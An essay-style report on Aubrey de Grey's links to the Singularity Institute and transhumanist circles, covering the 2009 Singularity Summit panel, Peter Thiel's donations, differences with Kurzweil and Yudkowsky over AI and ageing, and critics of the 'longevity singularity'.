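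Other speakers at the 2009 Summit expected machines to become part of people. Kurzweil predicted that people would do more and more of their thinking in artificial parts outside the brain, and the philosopher David Chalmers favoured replacing neurons one at a time with digital equivalents, according to the reviews that Ross collected. Either development would change human experience at least as deeply as a longer life would. De Grey's comparison works best for a future in which superintelligent machines remain separate from people, do what people want and leave most of the work to them.

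### What each could do for the other

De Grey told h+ that he saw "not all that much in common" between life extension and accelerating change. He thought the only strong connection was the attitude to the future that attracted people to both. In the talk, however, he saw "potential for synergy", because the defeat of ageing would leave people exposed to every other cause of death. He said causes other than ageing accounted for a third of deaths worldwide and a tenth of those in industrialised countries. Advanced machines could help prevent these deaths.

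If people stopped ageing and each had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any year, they would live another 1,000 years on average. To raise the average to 10,000 years, society would have to cut the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, and further anti-ageing medicine would not help. De Grey thought that people might learn to prevent asteroid impacts within about a century and to defuse nearby supernovae within 10,000 years, after which lifespans could be as long as the universe allowed.

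In his 2009 essay for Edge, de Grey had linked the singularity and the defeat of ageing more closely. Asked what would change everything, he declined to choose between self-improving AI, atom-by-atom assembly and the defeat of ageing, because each would speed up the others. Superintelligent computers would advance every other technology, he wrote, and defeating ageing would encourage society to attempt other ambitious projects. Later that year in New York, he ranked the defeat of ageing above the singularity, which he had not done in the essay.

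The Edge essay also ends unusually for a piece about the singularity, with de Grey predicting that progress would eventually slow down everywhere, as it had in aviation, because humanity would reach "complete satisfaction with its condition". People would then enrich their lives with the technology they already had.

This assumes that progress always depends on human motivation. A machine that improved itself and chose its own projects could continue after people had lost interest, unless its makers had built a stopping point into its goals. Rivalry could also keep people going, since a company or government satisfied with its technology might still fear being overtaken. De Grey's forecast therefore depends on solving the Friendly AI problem and on people no longer competing for power, and he did not explain how either would happen.

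### The panel with Yudkowsky and Thiel

About half an hour after his talk, de Grey joined Yudkowsky and Thiel for the panel "Changing the world". The fullest account is the live blog of the magazine The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter was hostile to the Summit's ideas and particularly to Yudkowsky. Al Fin's *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) names the reporter as Ari N. Schulman and quotes his later verdict that the final panel was "about nothing substantive". What he chose to record may reflect this view. Khan, who was more sympathetic, found the panel funny and thought Thiel was a little out of place.

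Vassar asked the panellists when they had realised they wanted to change the world. De Grey said that as a boy he had hoped to be a great pianist, until it struck him that after all the practice he would be just one more pianist. He chose to make a difference to the world instead, which eventually led him to work on ageing. Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. Thiel had wanted to be an entrepreneur from an early age and said that joining the cause came naturally once he learned about the singularity.

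De Grey and Thiel disagreed about how to persuade people. De Grey recommended "embarrassing people" into seeing how wrong they were, and mentioned the things they say in defence of ageing. Thiel preferred to explain his own position carefully, because people have different values and may have deep reasons for their beliefs. De Grey's approach might work on someone who accepts a bad argument without having examined it, but it is riskier with people who object to longer lives on religious or moral grounds, since ridicule gives them no reason to change their minds.

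Vassar also asked what they would work on if not the singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality, and Thiel chose competition, which he thought could be useful but could also crush people. De Grey chose existential risks other than ageing. If Schulman reported the answer accurately, de Grey was using the term loosely, because it usually means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and ageing kills individuals without threatening the species. The work he chose was still close to the institute's own.

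## Shared donors, boards and disagreements with Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists

Thiel, who sat on the 2009 panel with de Grey and Yudkowsky, had given money to both men's organisations. His gifts are the best-documented link between de Grey's work on ageing and the Singularity Institute.

### Thiel and Goertzel as donors

In September 2006 Thiel said he would give $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, the charity through which de Grey then raised money for SENS, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). Only $500,000 of this was unconditional, to be paid over three years for pilot projects, under the terms quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*. Thiel would give up to $3 million more by adding 50 cents to every dollar that others gave for SENS research before the end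 of 2009, so other donors had to give $6 million for the foundation to receive the full amount. Gifts to the Methuselah Mouse Prize did not count, according to a letter from the foundation in Fight Aging!'s *From Around the Healthy Life Extension Blogosphere*. No record has turned up of how much matching money Thiel eventually paid.

His support for the institute began slightly earlier. In February 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations, and in May 2007 he offered half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. In the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) put his donations at more than $100,000, probably well below the true total by then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, gives the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000 and lists it among past donors. The page's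 totals for recent donors include matching funds that their gifts attracted. If the same is true of past donors, Thiel's own share was smaller.

Thiel had a separate reason for supporting each cause. BioEdge's *Age Shall Not Weary Them, and PayPal Shall Pick Up the Tab* reported that he was backing de Grey to speed up research on ageing, "allowing many people alive today to enjoy radically longer and healthier lives". At the 2009 Summit, Myers reported, he called the singularity the most important economic, political and technological question. He also liked ambitious projects in general. His biography in Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* lists the mouse prize and the institute alongside the Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing communities at sea. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that in December 2010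 he held a fundraiser in San Francisco for eight such groups, including the SENS Foundation and the Singularity Institute, and offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group. Thiel's donations show that he thought both causes worthwhile, but they are not evidence that de Grey and Yudkowsky agreed with each other.

Ben Goertzel also supported both causes. He was the institute's director of research by July 2009, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). Two years earlier he had discussed "his investment in" the Methuselah Foundation on a podcast, according to Reilly's programme notes in *Artificial Intelligence with Dr Ben Goertzel Ph.D* (2007). The foundation was a charity, so this was presumably a donation. The notes don't include the amount, and the host has lost the recording.

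### Boards and meetings

Claims that de Grey sat on boards at Alcor, the Foresight Institute and the bioinformatics company Biomind are harder to check, and no document confirming them has turned up. Alcor stores people's bodies in liquid nitrogen in the hope that future doctors can revive them. *Life Begins at 140* (Finkel, 2010), published in GQ, reported that de Grey had signed up for this, which makes him a customer but not necessarily a board member. The evidence on Foresight likewise shows a connection but not a board seat. In the comments on Amor Mundi's *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008), a nanotechnology researcher called Richard remembered hearing him speak at Foresight's Vision Weekend in 2005.

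De Grey appeared at several other events with people from the institute's circle. The institute sponsored TransVision in 2004, where he was due to speak, and in 2009 he gave the same talk at the Singularity Summit and then the Humanity+ Summit. Time (2011) called him a "Singularity Summit veteran", although the lists of Summit talks include him only for 2009.

Speakers at these events did not all agree. At the 2010 Summit, according to Time, the biologist Dennis Bray argued that living cells could do things robots could not, because each cell has an enormous number of possible states.

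De Grey also had his own following among the institute's potential supporters and could reach them without its help. The Futurist magazine called him "something of a guru to the transhumanists of Silicon Valley", according to Fight Aging!'s *Immortality 2.0*. He visited the area every couple of months and often spoke at the offices of Google and Yahoo. At one lunchtime talk, he told about 50 Yahoo employees that many of them had a good chance of living to 1,000.

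### Kurzweil and the need for machines

Kurzweil and de Grey both expected some people alive today to escape ageing, but Kurzweil relied much more on future machines. Time described Kurzweil's aim as "staying alive until the Singularity", when advanced AI and nanotechnology could solve the problems that medicine had not.

Kurzweil described three stages, or "bridges", in a 2006 interview with Brown, *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*. People would first use existing knowledge to stay healthy. In 10 or 15 years they would have much more powerful biotechnology, including ways to switch genes off and replace worn-out cells. In about 20 years they would have nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would repair the body from inside and finish what biotechnology had left undone. In 2026, 20 years after the interview, doctors have neither Kurzweil's nanobots nor de Grey's full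 set of repairs.

De Grey's plan covers roughly the second stage, but he had no objection to the third. In an undated question-and-answer session on Reddit, he was asked whether he preferred nanotechnology, cyborgs or something else. According to Future Timeline, he replied "Anything that works!", but said he expected SENS to succeed first.

The two men also differed on the first stage. Kurzweil took up to 200 pills and supplements a day, according to Time, while de Grey took none and followed no special diet. Finkel explained that a few extra years meant little to a man aiming to live to 1,000. But on de Grey's own theory, a few extra years could add centuries to the life of someone who would otherwise die just before the first therapies arrived, so Kurzweil's pills would make sense if they worked.

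Kurzweil's clearest comment on de Grey is in the Brown interview, where he credited de Grey with comparing the body to a house. A house lasts as long as its owner keeps repairing it. Kurzweil said this was not yet true of the body because people understand houses, having designed them, but do not yet understand the body well enough to repair it comparably. He expected complete models of biology within twenty years.

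De Grey thought that repair required much less knowledge. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the brain would be especially hard to treat, he said that SENS did not need to know how it works, only how its molecules and cells change with age and how to restore them to a young adult's state. This is the main scientific difference between him and Kurzweil. If de Grey is right, doctors can start long before anyone has a complete model of the body, and waiting for superintelligence would cause needless deaths. The hardest repairs may have to wait for machines that can solve problems doctors cannot if Kurzweil is right.

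Kurzweil and de Grey were closer on dates. Kurzweil once predicted that within about a decade there would be a mouse that does not age, and that human therapies would follow a decade later. Fight Aging!'s *Another Kurzweil Interview* attributes the mouse forecast to de Grey's timeline, which assumed full funding from the start, and points out that nobody had provided that funding. Kurzweil does not mention the funding condition in the passage quoted there.

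### Whether AI should come first

Yudkowsky gave priority to AI, but no direct exchange between him and de Grey on the question has turned up, including in the accounts of their 2009 panel. The closest thing is de Grey's reply when 80,000 Hours presented him with an argument by Luke Muehlhauser, another leader of the institute. Muehlhauser had said that humanity would have many chances to destroy itself over the next two centuries, and that AI might be one of the first. He argued that AI, unlike other dangerous technologies, could prevent the remaining disasters if people built it correctly, so he thought nothing was more important.

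De Grey was not convinced that killing everyone at once was much worse than losing 150,000 people a day. The only difference he saw was that more people would exist in the long run, "but so what?" He added that ageing also makes people ill and miserable before it kills them.

At 150,000 deaths a day, it would take almost 150 years for as many people to die as are alive now, and others would be born in the meantime. Anyone who thinks it matters whether future generations exist will therefore consider extinction far worse than these deaths, and de Grey gave no argument against that view. Extinction would also be worse for people already alive, because it would kill the young along with the old. If SENS worked, each of them might lose centuries of life, so de Grey's hopes for medicine give him an unusually strong reason to worry about extinction.

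His practical argument was better. He strongly supported AI because, done right, it would solve every other technological problem, including ageing. But he expected a lot of progress against ageing before then, so he thought that pursuing both "as aggressively as possible" would save the most lives. An aggressive pace suits ageing research better than AI, where haste could cause the disaster that Muehlhauser feared. As an advisor, de Grey had himself worried that progress might be too fast.

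The interviewer had asked which organisation to fund with limited money, and "both" does not quite answer that. De Grey said that SENS could make a good start with $20 million a year and would reach diminishing returns above $100 million. A society could easily afford to fund both SENS and AI safety research, but a donor with $25 would still have to choose. SENS was a long way from diminishing returns, since the unconditional part of Thiel's pledge came to about $167,000 a year.

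Others in the circle had the same argument. *Utility and Engineered Longevity*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, responds to a writer who wanted to put self-improving AI ahead of longevity research. It argues that every day by which donors bring forward a cure for ageing saves about 100,000 lives, even if the cure comes too late for the donors. This is a good reason to fund ageing research, but it is also a reason to fund AI if AI would produce the cure sooner.

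### Remaining human

De Grey had a more modest idea of transhumanism than many people at the Summits. In the IEET transcript, he said that people often describe it as a move to a "post-human" condition, from which they would look back on twentieth-century humans as people now look back on Neanderthals. He disliked this description and preferred the definition that the biologist Julian Huxley gave in the 1950s, which de Grey summarised as "transcending, incrementally, our previous humanity". Under that definition people would remain human, and he thought the same logic applied to the singularity.

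Kurzweil wanted bigger changes than de Grey, whose programme would return an old body to the condition of a younger one. Kurzweil told Brown that nanobots would enter the brain, extend people's memory and thinking, and merge them with their technology. Time reported that he also considered moving minds into computers or robots.

His definition leaves open how much a person can gradually change and still be human. Someone who replaced their neurons one at a time would also change incrementally. De Grey's cheerful answer about cyborgs suggests that he had a preference about where transhumanism should lead but no firm objection to particular technologies.

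### Criticism of the "longevity singularity"

The critic Dale Carrico attacked de Grey's ideas on the blog Amor Mundi in March 2008. He took the term "longevity singularity" from the writer Bruce Sterling and used it for the date after which average life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. Carrico accepted that such a date was conceivable but argued that it was not inevitable, and that a rising average does not guarantee anything for a particular person, who could still die from an accident, violence or a new disease.

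De Grey accepted most of this, since he allowed for a century's delay and did not expect medicine to prevent every death. In a 2004 interview quoted by BioEdge, he estimated that people who did not age would live about 1,000 years on average if they died of other causes at current rates. He thought 5,000 years was more likely because they would become more careful.

Carrico's better point was about language. He asked why people who admit that everyone will still die talk about immortality, and complained that de Grey used religious images such as Methuselah and "Seven Deadly Things". A commenter replied by quoting de Grey, who blamed the press for the word "immortality" and said that it sells papers and makes the work look ridiculous. But de Grey was partly responsible for the impression, since he suggested calling the expected therapies "the fountain of youth" in his 2007 essay for Edge.

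Carrico also thought that only a lucky few would get the treatments. When asked on Reddit whether they would be for everyone or just the rich, de Grey answered "For everyone, absolutely for certain", according to Future Timeline. He gave no reason there, but he told 80,000 Hours that society would become "astronomically wealthier" with no sick people to look after. That would give governments a strong motive to pay for treatment, but it does not make universal access certain, especially in poor countries that could not afford the initial cost.

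The hardest criticism to answer concerned de Grey's comparison of the body to cars and houses. Carrico said that calling the body a repairable machine assumes what de Grey needs to prove. Richard, the nanotechnology researcher, argued in the comments that a house stays up if nobody disturbs it, but a living body has to work constantly to maintain itself. He added that a mechanic can guess what an unfamiliar part is for because someone designed it, but nobody designed the body. His example was Alzheimer's disease. SENS proposed to clear the protein plaques from patients' brains, but scientists did not know whether the plaques or something that formed earlier did the damage.

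De Grey could reply that doctors would not need to know which change had caused the disease if they restored everything to its youthful state. But real therapies remove particular things, and researchers with limited money need to understand causes to choose which to remove first, so his shortcut would save less work than he suggested.

Many specialists were harsher. Finkel reported that in 2005, 28 scientists wrote that the idea of SENS reversing ageing within our lifetimes commanded "no respect at all" among informed scientists. De Grey usually defended SENS by citing a contest run by the magazine Technology Review, which offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate. He told 80,000 Hours that no entry had persuaded the five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter. The contest was a very weak test of SENS, since an idea can deserve debate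 and still be wrong.

Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director, expected to see people live for centuries, but said that life extension had "very little, if anything, to do with the Singularity", according to Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*. He objected to linking the two, comparing them to house mice and raccoons, which people associate only because both live near humans.

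De Grey agreed that ending ageing did not require a singularity. In the IEET transcript, he called escape velocity much more likely than the singularity, because the singularity needed lasting public enthusiasm and money. But his own forecasts for ageing also depended on funding. He differed from Anissimov on what superintelligence could do for medicine. He told 80,000 Hours that a machine able to solve every technological problem would have a great deal to do with life extension.
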